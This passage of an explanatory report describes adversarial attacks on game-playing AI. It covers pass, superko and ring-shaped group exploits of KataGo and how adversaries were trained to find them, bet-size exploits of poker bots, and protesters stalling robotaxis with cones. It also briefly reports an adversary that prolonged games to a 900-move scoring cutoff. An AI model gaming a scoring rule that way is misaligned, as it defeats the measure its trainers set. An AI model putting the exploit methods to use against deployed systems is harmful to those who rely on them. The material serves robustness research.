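The repair also introduced a new weakness, because a player in a seki needs to be able to pass. Wang and colleagues give an example in which Black is to move, two empty points in the bottom-left corner keep a black group and a white group in a standoff, and the rest of the board is settled. The original KataGo, playing Black with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The altered version isn't allowed to pass, because the two points are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It plays on one of them, White plays on the other and captures Black's stones, and White wins by 25.5 points.

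That single forced move changes the result by 34 points. Under area scoring, a point that goes from Black to White changes the margin by two, because one player loses it and the other gains it. More search would not help the altered program, because the ban removes the pass after the search has finished. Even if the search finds that passing is the only good choice, the program has to play something else.

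The researchers discovered this flaw by training another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random settings. It consistently beat the altered program by setting up seki positions, but it lost to the original. A separate adversary, trained from scratch against the altered program, found a different weakness, involving rings of stones, that the original program also had.

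The ban was much broader than the problem. The attack worked because KataGo passed in positions where a second pass would make it lose the game. The ban also covered positions like the seki example, where a second pass would have made it win. Ordinary search can distinguish the two cases by scoring the board after both passes.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports another side effect of restricting passes. The researchers tested a version of KataGo that they had retrained to resist attacks, with one of KataGo's standard settings for discouraging passes switched on. One adversary, when playing Black, began by passing several times. KataGo could have won immediately by passing too, since White's komi is the only score on an empty board. The setting prevented this, so the game continued and the adversary had time to carry out a different attack.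 Tseng and colleagues think that training with the setting off would probably just have produced another attack of the same kind.

Later versions of KataGo deal with some passing problems inside the search. KataGo's release notes *Various bugfixes for search and training* describe a rare fault in which the search tried an unlikely pass, and the opponent's pass in reply then delayed or prevented the correction of a bad evaluation. The developers added a workaround and made the search more sensitive to whether the rules require players to capture dead stones before the game ends. The notes present these changes as a response to odd behavior noticed in the previous week or two, and do not mention the pass attack.

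### The gift attack

The second attack uses the superko rule, and it beat KataGo at a strength well above the level at which the pass attack stops working. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, eight times the 64 visits at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took about 1,860 GPU-days, which is 6% of the computation used to train the KataGo network and about 90 times the computation used for the pass attack.

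The attack relies on a situation that Go players call "sending two, returning one". In its basic form, it takes three moves:

1. White has a stone at point A, next to the empty points B and C. White adds a stone at B, which makes a group of two whose only liberty is C.
2. Black plays at C and captures both stones.
3. Black's stone at C now has a single liberty, at A. White would like to play there and capture it.

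But White's recapture would leave a white stone at A and nothing at B or C. This is the same arrangement as before the first move, so positional superko forbids the recapture.

In the attack games, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones like this and then needs the recapture that the rule forbids. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that capturing the two revives one of the adversary's own dead groups, and KataGo loses the game. A human can avoid the trap by not offering the stones, for instance by connecting at the point where the adversary would capture.

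KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. That input probably came too late to help, because it describes the current position, and the recapture becomes illegal only after KataGo has given the stones away and the adversary has taken them. To avoid the mistake, the network would have to predict the ban two moves earlier.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' LessWrong post about the study, a KataGo developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. The network had apparently not learned that the rule mattered there, and the developer's best guess was that it had overgeneralized. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes come up fairly often in real games where the order of moves makes them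 harmless. The shape would therefore have been safe in almost all of the network's experience.

This is the kind of shortcut described earlier. The trap also depends on the distinction between positional and situational superko, which Tromp considered nearly irrelevant. If White recaptured at once, the earlier board position would return, but with Black to move instead of White. Situational superko would allow that recapture, but positional superko forbids it.

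The developer's guess explains why the network missed the danger of giving away the stones, but not why it played the move. Tseng and colleagues point out that giving them away would not benefit KataGo even without superko. The network therefore seems to have both played a pointless move and failed to account for the rule that made it disastrous.

KataGo's developers already knew about the underlying situation. They discuss it at length in their published rules, last revised in 2021, because it can make games repeat endlessly, and they note that many Chinese tournaments prohibit the maneuver. They expected a network trained under a simpler repetition rule to work fine, "for all practical purposes", in a program that enforced such a ban. This was reasonable for games against ordinary opponents, who have no particular reason to aim for these positions.

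To save time while training the adversary, Tseng and colleagues added a rarely used rule of their own, under which full-size games ended after 900 moves and the board was scored as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games to the limit through long series of captures and recaptures, possibly because it could be ahead at move 900 in positions it would have lost if play had continued. When the researchers began counting these games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they made the penalty worse than that for the heaviest possible ordinary defeat.

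More search weakens the gift attack, as it does the pass attack, but the gift attack requires far more search to weaken. According to the KataGo developer, the network's blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search can get past it fairly easily. The adversary was also highly specialized and did much worse against other KataGo networks of the same design. The weakness was more widespread, because older networks also misjudged the gift positions when the developer checked them. The developer added such positions to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the same adversary won none of its 200 test games against a network released that May.

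## Go: a rare board shape and the trained opponent that found it

The most damaging published attack on KataGo relies on a board shape, not on an unusual scoring or repetition rule. The shape is a large group of stones that closes into a ring, which KataGo tends to judge safe until just before the opponent captures it. It is legal, easy for people to understand and very uncommon in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues did not know beforehand that Go programs had trouble with it. They discovered the weakness by training an adversary against a version of KataGo that the pass attack could no longer beat.

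### A group that closes on itself

Most groups in Go branch like a tree, so following the connected stones in any direction eventually leads to an end. A *cyclic group* forms a closed ring, usually around some of the opponent's stones. The ordinary capture rule applies to it, and its liberties can lie both inside and outside the ring.

A surrounded group's survival depends mainly on its *eyes*, small empty spaces that the group encloses completely. An opposing stone placed in a one-point eye has no liberties, so it achieves nothing unless it fills the group's last liberty. A group with two eyes is permanently safe because neither eye can be its last liberty while the other remains. A surrounded ring without two eyes usually has to break out or capture some of the stones around or inside it to survive.

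In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edges, which gave KataGo the center. From move 74 it used the dead-looking stones to start an encirclement, and over more than 100 moves KataGo built an isolated ring while the adversary surrounded it. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find, but it didn't, and the ring was lost.

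In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates of the same games change more slowly and are less confident.

### Learning from games against a frozen victim

KataGo learned by self-play. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in mostly the same way, but against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, a method they call *victim-play*. The adversary learns only from positions where it is about to move, because its network is trained to imitate the moves in its data and would otherwise learn to play like KataGo.

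The adversary's network starts with random weights because gray-box access does not allow the attacker to copy KataGo's, and because a random start encourages the adversary to explore strange strategies instead of becoming a slightly better Go player. But a random player loses almost every game against a strong opponent, and a long series of losses provides little information about which moves were better. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game, which the network can learn even from games it loses.

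The researchers also started the adversary against weaker opponents. KataGo's developers publish the networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could first play against an early network that used no search. It moved on to a later network when it won more than half of its games. Once it reached the strongest network, the researchers raised the victim's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. From two visits onward, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before the next step. This *curriculum* had 28 stages.

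### A search that predicts the victim's mistakes

The adversary also searches before it moves, but an ordinary tree search would work badly because it assumes that the opponent evaluates positions the way the searching program does. Suppose the adversary threatens a ring and only one reply saves it. If the simulated opponent finds that reply, the threat looks worthless, so the search has to predict whether KataGo would find it.

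Wang and colleagues therefore use two different rules inside the search. When it is the adversary's turn, the search picks the move *c* with the highest score:

score(*c*) = V(*c*) + α × P(*c*) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(*c*))

Here V(*c*) is the average estimated result of the positions examined so far after *c*, and P(*c*) is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to *c*. N is the number of positions examined from the current one onward, n(*c*) is the number of those that follow *c*, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves with good estimated results so far, and the second favors moves that the network rates as probable but the search has seldom tried. This is close to the rule KataGo uses.

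For example, if α = 1 and N = 101, the square root is 10. A move with an average value of 0.3, a probability of 0.6 and 59 examined positions scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 10/60 = 0.4. Another with an average value of 0.2, a probability of 0.3 and nine examined positions scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.5. The search tries the second move next, although its average value so far is lower.

On KataGo's turns, the search runs KataGo's own network on the position and samples a move from the resulting probabilities, without using a score. If the network assigns a 2% probability to the reply that stops the threat, KataGo misses the threat in about 98 of 100 samples. V, N and n exclude positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.

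This prediction is exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's play with search. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that the adversary had lost. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it, partly because the adversary's search did not predict that KataGo would defend.

A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move would take about 2.5 million visits. Simulating fewer of KataGo's visits can still help. Wang and colleagues tested this on five positions in which the adversary had thrown away a winning advantage against KataGo playing with 1 million visits. Simulating 10 visits was enough to find the right move in two of them,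 100 visits in three, and 100,000 visits in all five.

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, called *approximate best response* because the trained agent stands in for the best possible opponent. This method also uses the opponent's policy during search and gradually increases how much the opponent searches. Against a copy of AlphaZero playing Go, the trained agent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The copy was proprietary, so outsiders could not test it. Wang and colleagues estimate that its strength with 800 visits was between that of a top-300 player and slightly above that of the best human.

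Neither method uses the victim's internal calculations. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested how much access to them would help in a simulated football game. Adversaries with access to the activity inside the victim's network did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary adversaries after 50 million. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually have this access and attackers usually do not, so it could give developers a head start in finding weaknesses.

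### Results against more and more search

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against the altered KataGo described earlier, with its restriction on passing. They also tested the adversary against the original program to check whether the alteration had caused the weakness.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Passing restricted | 1,048 | 100% |
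| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Passing restricted | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The restriction on passing clearly did not cause the losses. KataGo is already much stronger than any human player at 4,096 visits, so this attack succeeds far beyond the level at which the pass attack stops working. The last two rows are less precise. With 50 games, a measured win rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%, so the fall from 82% could be chance. The researchers also split KataGo's search across 1,024 parallel threads to finish those games in a reasonable time, which tends to make a program weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and few users would wait that long.

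Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It needed only about 1 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but the later games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much in them. An attacker could have stopped sooner. A version trained with 4.7% of KataGo's computation won 65% of games against the restricted program at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%.

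More search helps KataGo. The team's Go expert chose ten positions from games KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary, each at the last moment when KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with about 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits.

The adversary partly adapted to this during training. In 25 games it won against opponents with less search, KataGo's last chance to escape the trap came on average 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured. In 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Detecting these longer traps requires searching further ahead.

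KataGo can also miss shallow traps. In one position the trap was three moves deep, and KataGo chose the wrong move with 1 million visits but not with 2.5 million. It probably missed the right move because its network rated the ring as safe, so the search spent little time on moves that threatened or defended it. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five.

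### How the attack developed during training

Early in training, before it used rings, the adversary won in various ways that the team's expert could not describe as a consistent strategy. These wins were mostly against weak KataGo networks that had trouble judging liberties.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary began letting KataGo build a very large group with few liberties, with scattered adversary stones around it that KataGo could capture. KataGo often lost the group by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two parts connected. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not. The method beat the strongest network when that network played without search, but almost never worked against it at 4,096 visits.

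Around the same time, the adversary began to win less often against one of the early networks, while doing better against later ones. The expert attributes this to the early network playing defensive moves more often when it was far ahead. Many were unnecessary, but some happened to save the large group. Human beginners defend similarly when they cannot tell whether a group is in danger.

From about 270 million steps onward, the adversary mainly attacked rings. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, when it started to set traps that took more moves to complete. So the curriculum seems to have mattered a great deal. Each increase in KataGo's search stopped some of the attacks that had worked before, and the adversary had to find others that the search handled worse.

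The adversary also needs enough space to build the ring. In tests on smaller boards, it built rings and won games only when the board was at least 12×12.

### Novices beat the adversary, and an expert can copy it

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 points playing White. It then played over 2,300 games in a month on the public Go server KGS, where it was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo easily beats novices, and a novice beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues look for this kind of circle as evidence of a specific weakness.

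One flaw in these tests was that the adversary's search predicted its human opponents' replies as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because their adversaries also do poorly against versions of KataGo that those adversaries had not trained against.

The strategy was simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without a computer's help. He set up a small group and let the program form a ring around it. He then surrounded the ring and made its capture certain before the program reacted. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

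Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was unconnected to the researchers and was then the strongest program available on KGS. He also won when he gave it handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with a nine-stone handicap would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, says that this was a newer network that KataGo's creator, David Wu, had trained for a tournament, and that it should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary trained against. He beat Leela Zero, a separate Go program, at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

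The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted the other programs' moves. A human player can adjust the plan as the game goes on. Still, both programs were playing at a superhuman level, and a normal player of the adversary's strength would be expected to win none of those games.

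These results suggest that the programs share the weakness, but that the adversary learned to exploit it in a way fitted to KataGo. Pelrine had no access to the inner workings of JBXKata005 and did not need thousands of practice games against it, so an attacker could train an adversary against a public program and use the weakness it finds against a private one.

### Counting the same liberties again

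Wu thinks the networks learn a faulty way to estimate a group's strength. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, he compares it to starting anywhere on a group and walking in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until each path ends. That works for a group that branches, but in a large ring the path never ends, so the network counts the same liberties two, three or more times and rates the ring as strong.

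The design of KataGo's network makes this plausible. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points, so information about one end of a large group reaches the other end only after many layers. Suppose a ring has four liberties, and each stone passes a running total to the next. After one trip around the ring the total is four, after two it is eight, and nothing in the total shows that the same four liberties were counted twice. Counting an eye twice would be worse, since a group with two real eyes is always safe. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers cover the whole shape and they come up constantly.

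Training would do little to correct the error. Wu estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. If rings where it could fail appeared in as many as 0.1% of KataGo's roughly 57 million training games, that would be about 57,000 games. But the method still gives the right answer when a large ring survives, as many do, either because the ring has enough liberties or because points that would not count as eyes in a branching group do count in a ring.

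The best evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgment comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the color of one stone, which broke the ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and did not alter any group's liberties, any group's chances of survival or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A pair they constructed by hand gave the same result.

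They then compared the activity inside the network. Each layer of KataGo's network produces 256 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the ring and the broken ring. The same channels stood out more faintly in a third pair, where the ring was safe either way, but not in a fourth, where the ring was already broken and the change made no difference. These channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions.

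This shows that the channels respond to whether a ring is complete and that training on rings alters them, but not that the network counts liberties or that the mistake begins in those channels. The two networks already differed markedly by layers 21 and 22, so layer 26 may only carry the result of an earlier error. The researchers did not change the channels to see whether KataGo's judgment would improve, and they examined only four pairs of positions.

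Tseng and colleagues later built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that does not rely on passing information between neighbors in this way, and it lost to rings too. This counts against part of the explanation, and they suspect self-play is the cause instead. Before that result, Wu put his confidence in the general account at above 70%. The part about rare data still fits the result well, since a different network could learn a different faulty method if the fault seldom led to losses in its training games. In the forum thread, Wu says that programs of this kind all seem to learn "one wrong algorithm or another".

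Wu had also noticed a couple of years earlier that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudged rings. Specialists therefore knew about the error before the attack, but the shape was rare in ordinary play, and they did not know that an opponent could create it in game after game, as the adversary did to win reliably.

### Other known weak spots of Go programs

Wang and colleagues list several other weaknesses, largely from discussions with Wu. The most familiar involves the *ladder*, often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at every step. The group dies if it runs into the edge or enemy stones, and escapes if it reaches friendly stones. The result may depend on a stone dozens of moves away. A person can follow the diagonal by eye, but programs can get ladders wrong even with thousands of visits. KataGo's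 developers solved the problem by writing separate code that works out ladders and gives the results to the network.

Programs also occasionally fail to detect that they or their opponent can capture a very large group on the next move. The known cases involved slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would still judge correctly. KataGo reduces these errors in the same way, with ordinary code that counts liberties and supplies the counts as input. The counts did not prevent the ring attack because they reflect only the current board, and a ring is usually in danger several moves before its liberties run low.

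Some opening sequences are hard because a player has to find particular, strange-looking moves to avoid falling behind, as in the most complicated variations of a corner pattern called the Flying Dagger. KataGo's developers added many of these variations to its training, but some other programs still play them poorly. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the transformer program built by Tseng and colleagues lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after getting into trouble in a complicated corner pattern.

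Someone had to notice each of these weaknesses and then find a way to describe it in code or collect examples of it. Wu used examples for rings too, and began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022.

Other failures appear only in positions that a program would be unlikely to reach by itself. Wang and colleagues constructed one such position, in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win with a simple strategy of connecting two columns whenever White plays between them. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. Black has to reply correctly every time, so even a small error rate per move can lose many games. If Black needed 20 correct replies and got each one right 97.5% of the time, it would lose about 40% of games.

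Mirror play is the oldest trick on the list and the least effective. One player copies the other's moves, reflected across the board, and hopes the opponent never exploits the symmetry. Developers generally do not train programs against it. Go games are long, and an ordinary good move usually breaks the symmetry eventually. When Wang and colleagues tried a simple mirroring program against the version of KataGo with restricted passing, it won very rarely, even though KataGo played without search.

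## Poker: bet sizes the program never studied

Large rings could have come up in KataGo's training games, but the strongest no-limit poker programs of the mid-2010s trained on a version of the game from which their designers had removed most of the legal bets. An opponent could exploit this gap by betting an unusual number of chips.

These programs played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. At the start of each hand, one player puts a *big blind* into the pot and the other puts in half as much. Each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. With no bet to match, a player can check, which means staying in without betting. Bets can be any whole number of chips up to everything the player has left. A player who bets everything goes *all in*. In the usual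 research version, the big blind is 100 chips and both players start every hand with 20,000.

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/h. A player who immediately folds every hand loses the big blind half the time and the small blind the other half, an average of 750 mbb/h.

### A smaller game with a short menu of bets

The full game is too large for a program to go through even once, so designers wrote a reduced version, called an *abstraction*. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe how the most successful competition programs did this. The reduced game grouped similar hands and treated each group as a single hand. It also allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the current pot. The program then approximated an equilibrium of the reduced game, typically by playing it repeatedly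 and shifting toward actions that would have done better.

The equilibrium's guarantee therefore applied only to opponents who stuck to the bet sizes the program had trained on. More training could not extend it to other sizes, because they had zero probability of appearing in any training hand.

When an opponent bet an amount that wasn't on the menu, the program used *translation*, which means it treated the bet as a nearby size from the menu and looked up the reply to that size. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports that all the leading entrants in the annual computer poker competition did this. Treating a $101 bet as $100 does little harm. But if the menu contains only $100 and $200, the best reply to a $150 bet probably differs from the reply to either.

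### How the program loses track of the pot

The errors can build up over a hand. In this invented example, the program has studied only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it treats every other bet as the nearer of the two, measured as a fraction of the pot. The second round starts with 1,000 chips in the pot, half from each player. The opponent bets 1,600, which the program treats as 1,000 and calls. In the third round, the opponent bets 1.6 times the actual pot, and the program again treats this as a pot-sized bet and calls. In the last round, the opponent goes all in.

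| | Actual hand | Program's reduced game |
|---|---|---|
| Pot at the start of the second round | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pot after the first bet and call | 4,200 | 3,000 |
| Pot after the second bet and call | 17,640 | 9,000 |
| Cost of calling the all-in bet | 11,180 | 15,500 |
| Chance of winning needed to break even | 28% | 39% |

A player with a one-in-three chance of winning should call, because calling gains about 2,150 chips on average compared with folding. The program folds because the same call loses chips in the reduced game.

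The opponent can also profit with hopeless cards. In simple models of poker, a player at equilibrium folds to a bet *b* into a pot *p* with probability *b*/(*p* + *b*), which makes a bluff break even. The program folds 15,500/24,500, or 63%, of the time, which is right for the reduced game, but 39% would be right in the actual hand. A bluff therefore wins 17,640 chips 63% of the time and loses 11,180 otherwise, for an average profit of about 7,050 chips, or 70 big blinds. With a strong hand, the opponent gains from the earlier misreadings, because the program calls a bet of 1,600 as readily as one of 1,000.

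Some programs used a softer form of translation that chose at random between the two neighboring sizes. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, gives the rule used in Claudico, a program he helped to build. If *A* and *B* are the menu sizes below and above a bet *x*, all as fractions of the pot, the chance of reading the bet as *A* is

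f(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

For the first bet in the example, *A* = 1, *B* = 19.5 (all in) and *x* = 1.6. The program would treat the bet as pot-sized 74% of the time and as all-in 26% of the time. It still gets the size wrong every time, but an opponent can no longer predict which of the two sizes it will use.

Claudico played 80,000 hands against four leading specialists in 2015 and lost by about 92 mbb/h, just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level. In one hand, it folded an ace and a four after putting in close to 10,000 chips, because translation had led it to a strategy for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000. It needed about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about a 33% chance against the opponent's cards. In another hand, a player raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on the menu. The random rule had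 about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a good hand with about three quarters of its chips already in the pot.

Ganzfried reviewed the logs of both hands with Doug Polk, one of the four specialists, who agreed that the plays would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size the program assumed. Ganzfried calls this the *off-tree problem* because the hand has left the tree of betting sequences that the program solved. Each such mistake was unlikely, but he warns that they add up against opponents who know about them and try to cause them. Some programs from the University of Alberta made bets intended to bring the pot back to a studied size, but those bets could be bad in themselves.

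### Local best response

Competition results could not show how much an opponent might gain by using bet sizes a program had never studied, since the other programs mostly used similar sizes. Lisý and Bowling therefore built a simple opponent called *local best response*. Its access is similar to the gray-box access of the Go attacks, since it can query how the program would act with any private cards in the current situation. Unlike the adversaries that beat KataGo, it needs no training.

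It starts by giving equal probability to every pair of private cards the program could hold. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would take that action with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the program would raise with aces 80% of the time and with a weak hand 10% of the time, a raise multiplies the odds of aces against the weak hand by eight.

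To choose its own action, local best response assumes that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand, unless the program folds immediately to its bet. With no earlier bet to match, the value of betting *b* into a pot *p* is

U(*b*) = *F* × *p* + (1 − *F*) × [*w* × (*p* + *b*) − (1 − *w*) × *b*]

where *F* is the chance that the program folds and *w* is the chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 1,000 chips and local best response would win 42% of the time by checking, which is worth 420. If it bets 1,000, the program folds 60% of the time, and the hands that remain are stronger, so *w* falls to 30%. The bet is worth 600 + 0.4 × (600 − 700) = 560, which is better than checking. Local best response repeats this calculation for every bet size it considers and picks the most profitable action. It uses the actual pot, whereas the program's chance of folding depends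 on the translated one, so it finds bet sizes that translation handles badly.

As with the trained adversaries, this opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because it plays legal poker and cannot win more on average than the best possible opponent. The two sides swap seats, so perfect play by both would average zero and the winnings need no correction for seat advantage.

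The bound can be very loose. An opponent can win about 50 big blinds per hand from a player who always calls, by waiting until all the cards are dealt and then going all in with the better hands. Local best response won only 34 because it went all in as soon as it became the favorite. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

### What bets outside the menu cost

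The clearest test used a program that distinguished every possible hand. To make room for this, its designers limited it to folding, calling, betting the pot or going all in. The best possible opponent limited to the same actions could win 90 mbb/h from it, so the program had nearly solved its reduced game.

Lisý and Bowling then let local best response choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, from 5% of the pot upward. It won 2,403 mbb/h, more than three times what the program would have lost by folding every hand. Softer translation reduced the program's loss to 1,981 mbb/h. Against the original translation, local best response still won 1,849 mbb/h with only five bet sizes (the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all in).

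The table compares this program with three from the computer poker competitions. Positive numbers are winnings for local best response in mbb/h.

| Options for local best response | Full-card program | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call | −424 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | −536 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 2,403 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

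Against the full-card program, local best response lost heavily until it could use bets outside the menu. The competition programs already lost thousands to pot-sized and all-in bets, which were almost always on their menus. Translation played little or no part in those losses. Lisý and Bowling attribute them to the grouping of cards, which made the programs play different hands alike while local best response took its exact cards into account. When they gave it all the bets on Hyperborean's own menu, it won 4,789, slightly more than with the 56 sizes. (Extra options can lower its winnings because its method of choosing is so crude.)

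Simplifying the cards therefore hurt the competition programs more than simplifying the bets did. But a program with limited memory can represent one in more detail only by representing the other in less. Researchers are still working on card grouping. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) uses the language model GPT-5.5 to devise the groups for situations late in a hand, and reports that grouping still performs somewhat worse than solving those situations in full.

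None of these losses were visible in ordinary matches. The top three programs of the 2016 competition finished within 24 mbb/h of each other, but the two that Lisý and Bowling could test were each exploitable for more than 3,000 mbb/h. Slumbot beat Act1 in their direct match, although local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

### Solving the hand actually being played

A longer menu would make the rounding errors smaller, but the reduced game grows very quickly with each added size. Brown and Sandholm instead had the program work out a new reply during play, starting from the actual pot and bet. They call this *nested subgame solving* because the program repeats it whenever the opponent makes another bet outside the menu.

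In chess or Go, a program can analyze the current position without considering how the players got there. This is unsafe in games with hidden information. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first player has secretly chosen each option with probability 1/3, and a program calculates the second player's reply. Every reply scores zero on average, so the program may settle on always playing rock, which the opponent can then exploit as described earlier.

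Brown and Sandholm's solution adds an imaginary choice to the calculation. With each hand they might hold, the opponent can either continue or take a fixed payment equal to the estimated value of that hand after the best bet on the menu. The program looks for a reply that makes continuing no better than the payment, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing a bet that isn't on the menu. This protection depends on how accurate the estimates are. For a basic version of the method, Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, the program's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest it could reach by changing its play in those situations alone. In small test games where the menu lacked one of three bet sizes, nested solving cut exploitability to less than a tenth of its level under the leading translation method.

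Their program Libratus used this method in January 2017, when it beat four professionals by 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands. Two of them, Jason Les and Dong Kim, had been on the team that beat Claudico. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Science* that Libratus still usually rounded bets in the first two rounds, where it had a much longer menu. After each day's play, it looked for first-round bet sizes that the professionals used often and that were far from any size on the menu. It calculated replies to some of these overnight and added those it had solved well enough by morning. The program thus used the professionals' attempts to find gaps to decide which ones to close first, and the new replies were designed to hold up against any opponent. It is unclear from the match how much these repairs contributed, because Libratus used nested solving throughout.

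DeepStack, a program developed independently at about the same time, avoided translation in every round. It considered only a few bet sizes when it looked ahead, but always started from the actual situation. Schmid reports that local best response lost 775 mbb/h to DeepStack even when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the weakness the same test had exposed in the full-card program, though it does not prove that DeepStack was hard to exploit. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes another way to solve the actual situation from the early rounds onward, by looking only a limited distance ahead.

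A later program, *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021), also varied the bets it trained with. Its only options were to fold, to check or call, or to bet or raise by a single size, which it drew at random at the start of each hand from between half the pot and the full pot. Over many hands, its network therefore trained on a wide range of pot sizes, although each calculation considered only one size of bet. The program still took the opponent's exact bet into account.

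Local best response lost 434 mbb/h to Student of Games, but in that test it could only fold or call. It had lost almost as much, 424 mbb/h, to the full-card program under the same restriction, so the test would not have detected that program's weakness to unusual bets.

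## Driverless cars: seldom-needed traffic rules and unusual obstacles

Libratus could work out a reply to a strange bet because it had the complete rules of poker. A driverless car has no complete set of rules for the road, so its designers usually have it stop or ask a person for advice when it meets something strange. Several well-documented failures of robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, involved these fallbacks. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco deliberately made robotaxis stop. Later, without any attack, robotaxis stalled at unlit traffic lights and drove past stopped school buses.

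### Deliberate: a traffic cone on the hood

In July 2023, California regulators were deciding whether Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise could carry passengers in San Francisco at all hours. An anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. The group posted a video telling people to place a traffic cone gently on the hood of an empty robotaxi (Fortune, 2023).

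KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, describes two masked people using an orange cone to disable a driverless car. The car's side lights began to flash orange, and it stayed where it was. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that a disabled car remained stuck until a technician arrived to reset it. The group disabled cars this way dozens of times within a few months.

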